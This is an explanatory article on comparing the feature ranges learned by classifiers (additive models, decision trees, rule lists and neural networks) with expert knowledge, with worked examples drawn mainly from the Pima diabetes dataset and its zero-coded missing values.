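# Checking the feature ranges a classifier has learned against expert knowledge

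## What it means to check a model's feature ranges

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, or classes, based on measurements called features, such as age, blood pressure or income. A hospital may use one to identify patients who are likely to develop diabetes, and a bank may use one to identify applicants who will probably repay a loan. An algorithm fits the sorting rule to past cases with known outcomes, and the fitted rule treats some values of each feature as evidence for a class and other values as evidence against it. Checking a model's feature ranges means comparing the values the model uses with the values that experts, such as doctors or loan officers, would expect, and then finding out why they differ where they do.

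Take a model that estimates a woman's risk of diabetes from two features: her plasma glucose two hours after a sugary test drink, and her body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Models of this kind usually work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a class divided by the probability of its absence. Where 268 women in 768 have diabetes, the log-odds are ln(268/500), or about −0.62; an even chance gives log-odds of 0. An additive model starts from a constant and adds one number for each feature:

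log-odds of diabetes = β₀ + f₁(glucose) + f₂(BMI)

The curves f₁ and f₂ are shape functions. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that adding a constant to a curve and subtracting it from β₀ does not change the model, so modellers often centre each curve to average zero over the population. A positive value then counts towards diabetes relative to that average, and a negative value counts against it.

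Suppose that β₀ is −0.62 and that the glucose curve is −0.7 below 126 mg/dL, +0.6 from 126 to 154, and +1.7 from 155 upwards. The learned range of glucose for the diabetes class is then 126 mg/dL and above. A woman with a glucose of 130 whose BMI contributes nothing scores −0.02, a probability of 49.5 percent, so the model does not quite predict diabetes even though her glucose is inside the learned range. At 160 she would score 1.08, or about 75 percent. The learned range shows only whether a glucose value raises or lowers the score, while the prediction depends on the sum of β₀ and all the features' contributions.

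The expert range is the corresponding range from domain knowledge. *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (2021) says that, on the same glucose test, 140 to 200 mg/dL means impaired glucose tolerance and 200 or more confirms diabetes. If an expert links everything from 140 upwards to the diabetes class, the model's range from 126 to 139 is an excess, a part of the learned range that lies outside the expert range. If the curve had turned positive only at 155, the range from 140 to 154 would have been a gap, a part of the expert range that the model does not use. An excess or a gap becomes a flag when someone records it for investigation. A flag does not establish that the model is wrong, and it depends on whose knowledge was used to set the expert range. *Medical-informed machine learning* (Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna, 2024) cites public-health guidance that puts people at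 severe risk when their glucose is at least 126 and their BMI is at least 30. Under that rule, the same model has no excess among women with a BMI of at least 30.

### The Pima diabetes data

The figures 268 and 500 come from a real dataset. Its original documentation, *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, describes 768 women of Pima heritage, aged 21 or over, from a population near Phoenix, Arizona. The eight features are number of pregnancies, two-hour plasma glucose, diastolic blood pressure, triceps skinfold thickness, two-hour serum insulin, BMI, a "diabetes pedigree function" summarizing family history, and age. The class is whether the woman showed signs of diabetes by World Health Organization criteria, meaning a two-hour glucose of at least 200 mg/dL at any survey examination or a finding in routine care. Of the 768 women, 268 met these criteria and 500 did not.

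The people whose records make up the dataset call themselves Akimel O'odham, and Radin (2017), in *Digital Natives*, traces how those clinic records became a public file. American government researchers had studied the Gila River community continuously since 1965. Smith, Everhart and colleagues (1988), in *Using the ADAP Learning Algorithm to Forecast the Onset of Diabetes Mellitus*, used some of the records to try out an early neural network that forecast who would develop diabetes within five years. They trained it on 576 women and tested it on the other 192. In 1990 a Johns Hopkins University researcher donated the file to the machine-learning repository of the University of California, Irvine, and it became standard test material, even for algorithms with no connection to medicine. Radin objects that the community lost control over data about its own illnesses, but researchers still reuse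 the file, recently in *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026).

On missing values the documentation has one word, "None". KEEL's *Pima Indians Diabetes data set*, a copy in another public collection, likewise lists no missing values, and then gives the lowest stored blood pressure and the lowest stored BMI as 0. No living person has either. mlbench's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, the copy that comes with a package for the statistical language R, points out the impossibility and adds a corrected version in which such zeros count as missing. *An enhanced diabetes prediction amidst COVID-19 using ensemble models* counts 5 zeros for glucose, 35 for blood pressure and 11 for BMI. For skinfold and insulin the percentages that Sirocchi and colleagues give work out at 227 and 374 women. The zeros also distort the averages in the documentation, as one can see by dividing each total by the number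 of women whom somebody actually measured:

| Feature | Women stored as 0 | Share of 768 | Mean in the documentation | Mean without the zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 5 | 0.7% | 120.9 | 121.7 |
| Blood pressure (mm Hg) | 35 | 4.6% | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| Skinfold (mm) | 227 | 29.6% | 20.5 | 29.1 |
| Insulin (μU/ml) | 374 | 48.7% | 79.8 | 155.5 |
| BMI (kg/m²) | 11 | 1.4% | 32.0 | 32.5 |

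*A Copula Based Supervised Filter for Feature Selection in Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025) notes that the released files contain literal zeros, so software that looks for blanks will find none. Deleting every zero would not repair the file, because zero is a normal number of pregnancies. *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* requires all feature values to be positive, which, taken literally, would exclude every woman who has never been pregnant. Telling a valid zero from an invalid one takes some knowledge of the subject. For blood pressure and BMI, zero is a forbidden range, meaning values that should not count towards any class.

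A flexible additive model fitted to the raw file can learn a separate contribution for a blood pressure of 0. Of all the women, 34.9 percent had diabetes, so, leaving the other features aside, that contribution will be positive if 13 or more of the 35 women recorded at 0 had diabetes, and negative if 12 or fewer did. Zero then falls into the learned range of one class, and a single woman's outcome could decide which. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions, can also include zero in a class's range, because its ranges are often open at one end. Sirocchi and colleagues print one path from a tree that predicts no diabetes when, among other conditions, BMI is at most 30.95. The BMI condition admits a value of 0, even though they had filled the missing values with medians before training.

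### Faithful, plausible, true

People who call a reported range "right" may mean that the model uses it, that experts agree with it, or that it holds among actual people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "faithfulness" for how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's reasoning process and "plausibility" for how convincing it is to humans. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction. Both papers are about language software, but the distinction applies to other models too. For feature ranges, plausibility can be defined more narrowly as agreement with a written expert range, which is easier to check. Whether the range holds among actual people is a separate question. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an interpretation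 can be plausible whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the interpretation is faithful.

A report on a single feature can be faithful to the model, plausible to an expert, or true of the population without being the other two. Suppose a model starts counting glucose as evidence of diabetes at 100 mg/dL, the expert would start at 140, and the risk in the population actually rises above average at 125. A report that gives the model's starting point as 100 is faithful but neither plausible nor true. If the report gives 140, it is only plausible. If it gives 125, it happens to be true of the population, but it misdescribes the model and the expert will reject it.

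A correct printout of a model that counts a blood pressure of 0 as evidence about diabetes would be faithful to the model but neither plausible nor true. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of plausibility without faithfulness, in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people have written, supplies reasons for a model's decisions. The reasons sound right, but nothing guarantees that the model used them. If the people who wrote the training explanations shared a mistaken belief, the reasons would also be false. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) observes that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by different reasoning.

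An unfaithful report of a model's ranges is dangerous for a range check when it is plausible, because the expert sees nothing to question. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such a report may deceive a user about the model's rationale, and Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge relying on one from a model that predicts reoffending. Something similar has happened with an approximation of a model rather than a text generator. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) report that the news organisation ProPublica found race to be important in an approximation to COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts, and wrongly inferred that it was important in COMPAS itself. They add that how COMPAS does depend on race remains unclear. An expert's objection to a range extracted this way would have been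 about the approximation rather than COMPAS.

An expert's approval is therefore no evidence that the extraction worked. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness entirely, arguing that people who already understood the model would not need an interpretation. This seems too strong for a small additive model, since anyone can read its curves and redo its sums. But their warning that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs proof still applies to the step from curve to range. One can test that step without an expert by feeding the model values on either side of a reported boundary and watching the score. They also suggest grading faithfulness by region of the input space, which suits ranges well because a report may be accurate between 90 and 180 mg/dL, where most of the cases lie, and poor outside that interval.

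A range can correctly describe who fell ill and still be wrong about what makes people ill. The pneumonia model that counted asthma as a sign of low risk was accurate about past patients, but using it to guide the treatment of new ones would have been dangerous.

### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

Testing may not reveal that a model has learned bad ranges, because the data developers hold back for testing normally comes from the same file as the training data. A random 192 of the 768 Pima women would include about nine with a stored blood pressure of 0, so a model that had learned from the zeros among the other 576 would be tested on records with the same error. If staff tended to skip the measurement for some reason connected with diabetes, the impossible range would even improve the test score. That improvement would vanish in a clinic whose software leaves the field blank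 or fills in a typical value. Rudin and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which models give the right answer for the wrong reason and so do excellently in training and poorly in practice.

Test accuracy is also too coarse for checking feature ranges. Only 11 women have a stored BMI of 0, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy over the whole dataset. When Sirocchi and colleagues trained and tested an ordinary decision tree on 100 different splits of the data, its accuracy averaged 71.2 percent with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so a 1.4-point loss would be hard to notice. They also trained a tree on features divided into clinical intervals. It averaged 68.8 percent, a difference they did not find significant. Yet in the branches they print as examples, one tree splits at age 29 and seven pregnancies and the other at age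 35 and one pregnancy, and accuracy gave little reason to prefer either set of ranges.

Sometimes a high accuracy figure hides a failure much larger than a misplaced boundary. In *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest (a model that pools many decision trees) to detect peripheral artery disease, which 94 of their 2,468 participants had. The model was 95.99 percent accurate but detected no cases. They also criticize some work on the Pima data for ignoring how common diabetes is in that community. They give the example of a test that catches 90 percent of people with a disease and clears 80 percent of those without it. Where 40 percent of people have the disease, about 75 percent of the positive results will be correct, but where 10 percent have it, only about 33 percent will be. A test set from the same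 community as the training set would not show this difference, because both have the same proportion of sick people.

### The order of the steps

The check has five steps: extract the learned ranges, ask experts for theirs, compare the two, investigate any flags, and act on the findings. In the Pima data, the learned range for blood pressure includes 0. A clinician asked which values are possible rules out 0, so the comparison flags the range. The analyst opens the 35 records and finds that 0 stands for a measurement nobody recorded. The analyst can then mark the zeros as missing, decide how to fill them, and retrain the model. *Federated Learning Architecture* makes the same repair before training, replacing the zeros with each feature's median.

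Experts need to be asked about the same outcome that the model predicts. The highest glucose value in KEEL's listing is 199, just below the diagnostic threshold of 200. An expert asked which values mean diabetes would say 200 and above, and that whole range would be flagged as a gap. The model would not be at fault, because it predicts who will develop diabetes within five years and its data include no values that high. Flags therefore need investigating before anyone changes the model. The cause may be a bad record, a faulty extraction, a badly posed question or a mistaken expert, and only some of these justify a change.

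Checking feature ranges takes time, and not every classifier needs it. Rudin and colleagues think that interpretable models are probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, and also where a person can verify or correct the output afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. These exceptions suggest a rough test. The stakes are high when a wrong output can harm somebody's health, liberty or livelihood and nobody can catch it in time. A diabetes forecast that decides who gets a follow-up appointment would usually qualify, as would an automatic refusal of credit, and decisions in criminal justice plainly do. COMPAS may require more than 130 input variables, and Rudin and colleagues report that typing errors in the inputs to opaque models may have kept people in prison years too long.

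## Reading class ranges from rules and additive models

Some classifiers, such as decision trees, rule lists and additive models, are simple enough for an analyst to read the learned ranges directly from the fitted model. These ranges still need careful interpretation, because two models that make identical predictions can show different ranges.

### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree takes each case from a first question, the root, to an end point, or leaf, which holds the predicted class. The ranges for a leaf are found by combining the conditions on each feature along the path to it. When several conditions limit the same feature, the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit apply. A feature with no conditions on the path can take any value.

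Suppose that a small tree for diabetes first asks whether glucose is above 127 mg/dL and predicts no diabetes if it is not. For the remaining women it asks whether BMI is above 30, and predicts diabetes if so. For those with a lower BMI it asks about glucose again and predicts diabetes only above 165. The path to that last prediction has three conditions: glucose above 127, BMI at most 30, and glucose above 165. The third makes the first redundant. The whole tree comes down to four rules:

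| Glucose (mg/dL) | BMI | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 127 or less | any | no diabetes |
| above 127, up to 165 | 30 or less | no diabetes |
| above 165 | 30 or less | diabetes |
| above 127 | above 30 | diabetes |

An expert checking a tree needs to see each rule whole, because a range in a rule applies only when the rule's other conditions are met. The diabetes tree sets a higher glucose threshold for women with a BMI of 30 or less. If "BMI of 30 or less" were listed alone as a range for diabetes, an expert would rightly object, even though the tree does not treat a low BMI as a sign of diabetes. Merging the rules feature by feature is also misleading. Between them, the two diabetes rules cover every glucose above 127 and every BMI, yet the tree predicts no diabetes for a woman with a glucose of 140 and a BMI of 24.

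Order also matters in a rule list, because the software stops at the first rule that applies. For example, a list might predict diabetes if glucose is above 165, otherwise predict diabetes if glucose is above 127 and BMI is above 30, and otherwise predict no diabetes. The software checks the second rule only for women whose glucose is 165 or less, so the rule's glucose range is 127 to 165, although its wording has no upper limit. This list makes the same predictions as the tree but never uses a BMI of 30 or less as a condition for diabetes, so that odd range came from the order of the tree's questions.

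A lender could exploit this freedom. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, look for ways to explain refusals without revealing the model. They work with decision sets, which are unordered collections of rules that give a positive prediction if any rule applies, and note that any tree or rule list can be written this way. If a rule refuses everyone with an income below 5K, the lender may give the reason as "income below 5K and age 20 or under". They count this as faithful because splitting the rule into one for people up to 20 and one for older people would change no decisions. But an auditor who collected such explanations would record an age range for a model that doesn't use age. The auditor could avoid this mistake by working from the model itself, or by changing only the age and checking whether the decision changes.

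Some methods add rules together into a score instead of using a single rule to determine the class. RuleFit, whose rules researchers have shown to clinicians, gives each rule a weight, so satisfying a rule only raises or lowers the score.

### Shape functions and the zero line

In an additive model with one curve per feature, what a glucose value contributes does not depend on the woman's BMI or age. The general form is

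g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no class is the probability of that class. The link function g normally converts this probability to log-odds in a classifier. As in the earlier glucose example, a feature's learned range for the positive class is the set of values where its shape function is above zero. Values where the function is below zero belong to the other class.

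*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* uses the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely available additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees. The curves are stepped because the model groups a feature's values into bins and gives every value in a bin the same score. According to Zhong and colleagues, additive models with stepped curves are also the most common kind in financial risk scoring. An analyst can extract a range from a stepped curve by listing the bins with positive scores.

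Suppose a diabetes model has five BMI bins, and its developers centred the scores on the women of clinic A. Clinic B, where fewer women have a high BMI, then adopts the model.

| BMI | Women in clinic A | Score centred on A | Women in clinic B | Score centred on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 25 | 10% | −1.0 | 35% | −0.6 |
| 25 to 29.9 | 20% | −0.6 | 25% | −0.2 |
| 30 to 34.9 | 30% | −0.2 | 20% | +0.2 |
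| 35 to 39.9 | 20% | +0.4 | 10% | +0.8 |
| 40 and over | 20% | +1.0 | 10% | +1.4 |

When the scores are centred on clinic A, the learned range for diabetes is a BMI of 35 and above. The same scores average −0.4 among the women of clinic B, so centring on B adds 0.4 to every score and subtracts 0.4 from β₀. The predictions stay the same, but the learned range now begins at 30. If the expert range also begins at 30, the analyst finds a gap from 30 to 34.9 only when the scores are centred on clinic A.

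A range learned by an additive model should therefore be reported with the population that set its zero line. Differences between bins do not depend on the zero line. Moving from the 25–29.9 bin to the 35–39.9 bin adds 1.0 to the log-odds in both clinics. If an expert can say where risk starts to climb, rather than where it exceeds the average, the analyst can compare that answer with the curve wherever the zero line falls.

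Software can also put the zero line somewhere unexpected. *neuralGAM* (2025) describes a package for fitting additive models with neural networks and compares its curves with those of a spline-based package on simulated data. Both recovered the true shapes, but one type of plot showed centred curves while the package's uncertainty bands were on a different vertical scale. Readers need to know whether a curve is centred before they can interpret "above zero" on a plot.

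Each bin should come with a count of its cases, to show where a learned range has no data behind it. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* examines an EBM trained on pneumonia records. The model adds 0.22 to the risk of death for heart rates from 38 to 125, so the learned range for death includes normal pulses. No patient had a recorded heart rate in that interval. The value was missing for 91 percent of the patients and stored as 0, where the curve is at −0.04, and the model filled the gap from the abnormal rates on either side.

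### Pairs of features

Many additive models also include a few terms that depend on two features at once, which can improve a model a great deal. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) predicted the hourly demand for shared bicycles, which peaks at different hours on workdays and weekends. A model with only single-feature curves had a normalized squared error of 17.4 percent. Allowing low-order combinations of features cut the error to 6.23 percent, slightly below a neural network's 6.59 percent. When the task was to classify which of seven kinds of tree covers a plot of land, the same change raised accuracy from 72.4 to 82.2 percent.

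With a pair term, a feature no longer has a single learned range. For a given value of the second feature, the range is the set of values where the feature's own curve and the pair term add up to more than zero. Suppose a glucose of 126 to 139 contributes +0.2 by itself, and the pair term for glucose and BMI adds 0.3 when BMI is 30 or more and subtracts 0.5 when it is under 25. These glucose values then count towards diabetes in the heavier women (+0.5) and against it in the thinner ones (−0.3), so an expert range for glucose alone could not match both groups. The public-health guidance that combines a glucose of 126 with a BMI of 30 also uses the two features together.

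Pair terms also raise the question of uniqueness again, because effects can move between a pair term and the single-feature curves without changing any prediction, as *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows. For example, a score might be 1 for women with both high glucose and high BMI and 0 for everybody else. It can be written as a pair term alone, with both single-feature curves flat at zero, so that neither feature has a learned range of its own. It can also be written as a constant of 0.25, plus 0.25 for each feature that is high and minus 0.25 for each that is low, with a pair term that adds 0.25 if the two features are at the same level and subtracts 0.25 if they differ. The totals are the same, but glucose now has a learned range that includes its high values.

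Lengerich and colleagues resolve this by keeping in the pair term only what single-feature curves can't express. Their algorithm treats the pair term as a table. It subtracts each row's average from the row and adds it to the curve for that row's feature, does the same for the columns, and repeats until every row and column averages zero. It then moves any average left in the curves into the constant. When high and low values are equally common, this produces the second version of the score above.

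The averages depend on how common each combination of values is, so the choice of population matters here too. If only 10 percent of women had a high BMI, independently of their glucose, the difference between high and low glucose in the purified curve would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) applies the same kind of purification to larger collections of trees and also weights the averages by the actual data. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) treats the ambiguity as a known drawback of additive models with pair terms.

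### More than two classes

A model with three or more classes has a separate curve for each class and feature. It adds up a score F for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(Fₖ) / [exp(F₁) + exp(F₂) + … + exp(F_K)]

Suppose the classes are no diabetes, impaired glucose tolerance and diabetes, and at a glucose of 130 their curves are at +0.3, +0.6 and +0.1. If nothing else contributes to the scores, the probabilities are 31.6, 42.6 and 25.8 percent. Subtracting 0.4 from all three curves puts them at −0.1, +0.2 and −0.3. The probabilities stay the same, because every exponential in the formula shrinks by the same factor. Yet a glucose of 130 was in the learned range of all three classes before the subtraction and of only one after it. Since the amount subtracted can differ from one glucose value to the next, even the shapes of the curves are arbitrary.

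*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with six toy models that have three classes and a single feature. The curves all rise in one model, all fall in another and oscillate in a third, but all six models make identical predictions. In each, the probability of one class rises across the feature's range and the probabilities of the other two fall.

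Their convention selects one set of curves from all the equivalent ones. A class's curve must rise where the average logarithm of that class's predicted probability rises, and fall where it falls, with the average taken over the cases that have that feature value. Of the sets that satisfy this rule, the convention selects the smoothest, which is the one with the smallest total of squared changes along the curves. The curves can be calculated one step at a time. If the three curves change by +0.2, +0.5 and +0.8 between neighbouring values, subtracting the average leaves changes of −0.3, 0 and +0.3. If a sign then disagrees with the change in that class's probability, the procedure shifts all three changes just enough to correct it.

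The convention determines the shape of each curve but not its height, because adding a constant to an entire curve affects neither requirement. Before reading a range as the feature values where a curve is above zero, an analyst still has to centre each curve on a stated population and add the amount subtracted to a constant for that class.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on nearly four million American births from 2011, with twelve classes: alive, the ten leading causes of death, and other causes. The usual practice was to hold the curve for "alive" at zero and plot the other classes relative to it. Plotted that way, all eleven death curves fell as birthweight rose to 3 kilograms, and a medical expert asked why the risk did not differ more by cause. Medical experts confirmed the patterns that appeared under the new convention: the smallest babies had a lower risk of dying in an accident,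 and the risk of dying from a congenital malformation peaked at about 1.5 kilograms.

The older plots were correct as comparisons of each cause of death with survival. A very small baby can be less likely than other babies to die in an accident and still have higher odds of accidental death relative to survival, because so many of the smallest babies die of other causes. An expert range for a multiclass model therefore has to state whether it applies to the probability of a class or to its odds against a particular alternative.

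### When equally accurate models disagree

Conventions remove the differences between descriptions of one model, but they cannot help when several algorithms fit different models to the same data and those models perform about equally well. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) used a range of algorithms to fit additive models (GAMs) to ten datasets. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The average AUCs of the four best algorithms were within 0.2 percentage points of one another.

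The models' curves differed much more than their accuracy. On records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, a model with smooth spline curves showed a strong effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending. An EBM variant that improves the most useful feature at each step showed almost no effect. FLAM, which penalizes jumps in a curve, found no effect for length of stay, while in the spline model risk rose strongly with it. All three models had AUCs between 74.2 and 74.5 percent. If experts rule out any effect of race, a check would flag the spline model but might pass the EBM variant. Passing would not show that the variant is unbiased. As Chang and colleagues point out, a model that doesn't use race can pick up the same bias from features that correlate with it.

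The algorithm also affects whether an analyst can see an error in the data. In a set of intensive care records, someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332, and the patients without a measurement were mostly the healthier ones. The EBM and FLAM both showed a sudden drop in the risk of death at exactly 332, which any clinician would query. The spline curve could not bend that sharply, so it became distorted between 300 and 600 and understated the risk there.

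To test which algorithms recover true curves, Chang and colleagues kept the features of real datasets and generated new outcomes from additive models whose curves they knew. An algorithm fitted the known curves better when they came from a model of its own kind. Tree-based models showed a jump in risk at a blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth, so a sharp edge in a learned range may be an artefact of the method. The researchers scored each algorithm from 0 to 100 on its worst result across the models used to generate outcomes. FLAM averaged 53.8, a tree-based model built with the XGBoost package 52.2, the EBM 38.1 and splines 35.1. They recommended tree-based models overall, although the EBM scored only slightly higher than splines on this test. One of the researchers, Rich Caruana, had helped to develop the EBM.

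Later comparisons have mostly been about accuracy. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers covering 430 datasets and finds that neither consistently performs better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets, though the margin narrowed over time. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a spline model with pair terms on 300 datasets. The model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. They also cut regions out of the training data for 40 datasets and tested the model in those regions, where it lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a method based on boosted trees. These results make it hard to argue that readable models are too inaccurate to use, but they do not help an analyst decide which of two conflicting curves to believe.

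Correlated features are a major source of such conflicts. Suppose a file contains the same glucose reading twice, under two names. An additive model makes the same predictions whether it puts the entire glucose curve f on the first copy, puts it on the second, or gives the first copy 2f and the second −f. In the last case, high glucose raises the predicted risk of diabetes through one column and lowers it through the other.

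This can happen even when features are not exact copies, as long as a curve on one feature can roughly reproduce a curve on others, a condition statisticians call concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated an outcome that depends directly on three of seven features. One of these, X₅, was almost exactly the square of another feature, X₃. A model with the correct three features had a test error of 0.528. With X₃ in place of X₅, the error was 0.539, and the standard deviation over five runs was about 0.01 in both cases. An analyst could barely have told from test error which of the two features should have a learned range.

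One proposed remedy penalizes a model during training when its curves are correlated. When Zhang, Martinelli and John tried it on two features with a correlation of 0.9, the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, and the two features' separate effects remained hard to make out.

The order in which an algorithm takes up the features can also affect which one appears important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, studied boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Once a tree has used one of two correlated features, later trees are slightly more likely to use that feature again, and the advantage accumulates. In breast cancer data, where the radius, perimeter and area of a tumour measure nearly the same thing, repeated runs ranked the features very inconsistently,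 with a stability score of 0.376. Averaging over independently trained models raised the score to 0.925. These scores are for importance rankings in ordinary boosted trees, not for shape functions. The EBM takes the features in turn, which should reduce the problem but cannot remove the ambiguity between correlated features.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that feature attributions differ between models of different types even when their predictions match. A dataset's Rashomon set is the collection of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which two features are perfectly collinear and the set contains one model relying on each. According to *VAR* (2025), it has recently become possible to list the complete set for decision trees and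 additive models. Zhang, Martinelli and John propose showing experts several of these models instead of just one.

An analyst without the specialized software can approximate this by refitting the model with different algorithms and random seeds and recording the learned range each time. If BMI values from 30 to 34.9 have a positive score in 11 of 20 refits, the data do not determine whether those values belong in the range, so a gap there is weak evidence about the disease. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method by Cavus and colleagues that combines the feature-effect curves of many near-best models into one profile. This profile may describe the population more accurately than a single model does, but it may not match the model a clinic uses.

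## Reading class ranges from neural networks and other opaque classifiers

A neural network computes weighted sums of the features, passes each sum through a simple function (a hidden unit) and combines the results, so the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. It has no rules or shape functions to read. Large collections of trees, such as random forests, are also opaque in practice, although a single tree is readable. An analyst therefore has to calculate the ranges for these models. Some methods find the values that would keep one particular case in its class, some test a statement about every possible case, and others replace the model with a readable approximation.

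### Set inversion

Set inversion works backwards from a model's output to the input values that produce it. Jaulin and Walter introduced the technique in 1993 for estimating unknown quantities from imprecise measurements, and Adam and Likas applied it to neural networks in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance* (2022). Set inversion relies on interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, adding the range 1 to 3 to the range 2 to 5 gives 3 to 8. Replacing every operation in the network with its interval version turns a range of inputs into a range that is certain to contain every output those inputs can produce.

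For a single feature, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the other features at the values of one case, and start with the full range of the remaining feature.
2. Push that interval through the network to get a range of outputs.
3. Label the interval active if all of those outputs are in the target range for the class, inactive if none are, and undecided otherwise.
4. Cut each undecided interval in half and repeat, stopping when the pieces are narrower than a set width.

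Suppose a small network predicts diabetes when its score is above 0. With everything except glucose fixed at one woman's values, the score is

score = max(0, glucose − 100) − max(0, glucose − 150) − 20

Each max(0, …) is a hidden unit that turns negative sums into 0. The score crosses zero at a glucose of 120 and stays at 30 from 150 upwards. Starting from a full range of 100 to 200 mg/dL, set inversion proceeds like this:

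| Glucose | First unit | Second unit | Calculated score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 50 | −70 to 80 | undecided |
| 100 to 150 | 0 to 50 | 0 | −20 to 30 | undecided |
| 150 to 200 | 50 to 100 | 0 to 50 | −20 to 80 | undecided |
| 100 to 125 | 0 to 25 | 0 | −20 to 5 | undecided |
| 125 to 150 | 25 to 50 | 0 | 5 to 30 | active |
| 150 to 175 | 50 to 75 | 0 to 25 | 5 to 55 | active |
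| 175 to 200 | 75 to 100 | 25 to 50 | 5 to 55 | active |

Between 150 and 200 the true score is always 30, but the calculation gives −20 to 80 because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units depending on the same glucose value. Such overestimates lead to extra cutting but never to a wrong label. If the analyst keeps halving the interval from 100 to 125 and stops at pieces narrower than 4 mg/dL, only the strip from 118.75 to 121.875 remains undecided, with everything above it active and everything below it inactive.

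Adam and Likas summarize the result for each feature as a relevance score:

R = 1 − (length of active range / length of full range)

In the glucose example, 78.125 of the 100 mg/dL are active, so R is 0.22. A high score means that only a narrow range of values gives the required output. They tried the method on the Iris data, a standard set of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. They trained a network with two hidden units and set the target at an output between 0.8 and 1 for the flower's species. For one flower of the species *versicolor*, the results were:

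| Feature | R | Share of the full range that is active |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.249 | 75.1% |
| Sepal width | 0 | 100% |
| Petal length | 0.695 | 30.5% |
| Petal width | 0.210 | 79.0% |

The network would still have recognized this flower at any sepal width, but at less than a third of the possible petal lengths.

For a range check, the active range is more useful than R, which gives the range's length but not its position. A score of 0 is also ambiguous. It normally means that every value is active, but Adam and Likas also assign 0 when no value is active and no undecided strips remain.

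### What a range for one case means

A feature's active range consists of the values that would put one case in the class, given that case's other features. It can differ from the learned range, which in an additive model consists of the values that raise the score. In the additive diabetes model from earlier, the learned range of glucose is 126 mg/dL and above for everybody. The active range also starts at 126 for a woman whose BMI adds 0.5 to the score. If her BMI contributes nothing, it starts at 155, because the model gives her a probability above 50 percent only from that level.

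Active ranges also depend on the required output. At a cut-off of 80 percent, the woman whose BMI adds 0.5 has an active range starting at 155, and the other woman has none, because her probability never exceeds 75 percent. When Adam and Likas narrowed the target output to within 0.0001 of the network's actual output, the active ranges for the flowers shrank, and some became very narrow. An analyst who compares active ranges with an expert's should therefore state the cut-off and ask the expert about the same kind of patient.

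Adam and Likas show a whole species at once by stacking the active ranges of its flowers in one chart, with a line for each flower. An analyst could condense such a chart by calculating the share of cases in which each feature value is active. If a glucose value of 130 is active for 80 percent of women with a BMI over 35 and 10 percent of women with a BMI under 25, an expert can comment on each group separately.

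The method can also be applied to a misclassification. The two-unit network misclassified only one of the 150 flowers, a *versicolor* that it classified as a *virginica*. All four of this flower's measurements were outside their active ranges for *versicolor* and inside those for *virginica*. Each active range was calculated with the other three measurements held fixed, so this result does not identify one measurement as the cause of the error. Adam and Likas conclude only that each value was incompatible with the other three.

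### Different networks, random features and the limits of the search

Adam and Likas also trained a network with eight hidden units on the same flowers, and its ranges were very different. In the two-unit network, petal length was the most relevant feature for all three species. In the eight-unit network, both sepal measurements were irrelevant to recognizing *setosa* but mattered more for *virginica* than in the two-unit network. For many *virginica* flowers, the active ranges of the sepal measurements were split into separate intervals. A botanist would probably question a range in which sepal widths count as *virginica* in two intervals but not between them. The experiment cannot show which network learned better ranges, because both were trained on the entire dataset, leaving no flowers for testing. As with additive models, an analyst should refit a network several times before treating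 its range as a fact about the data.

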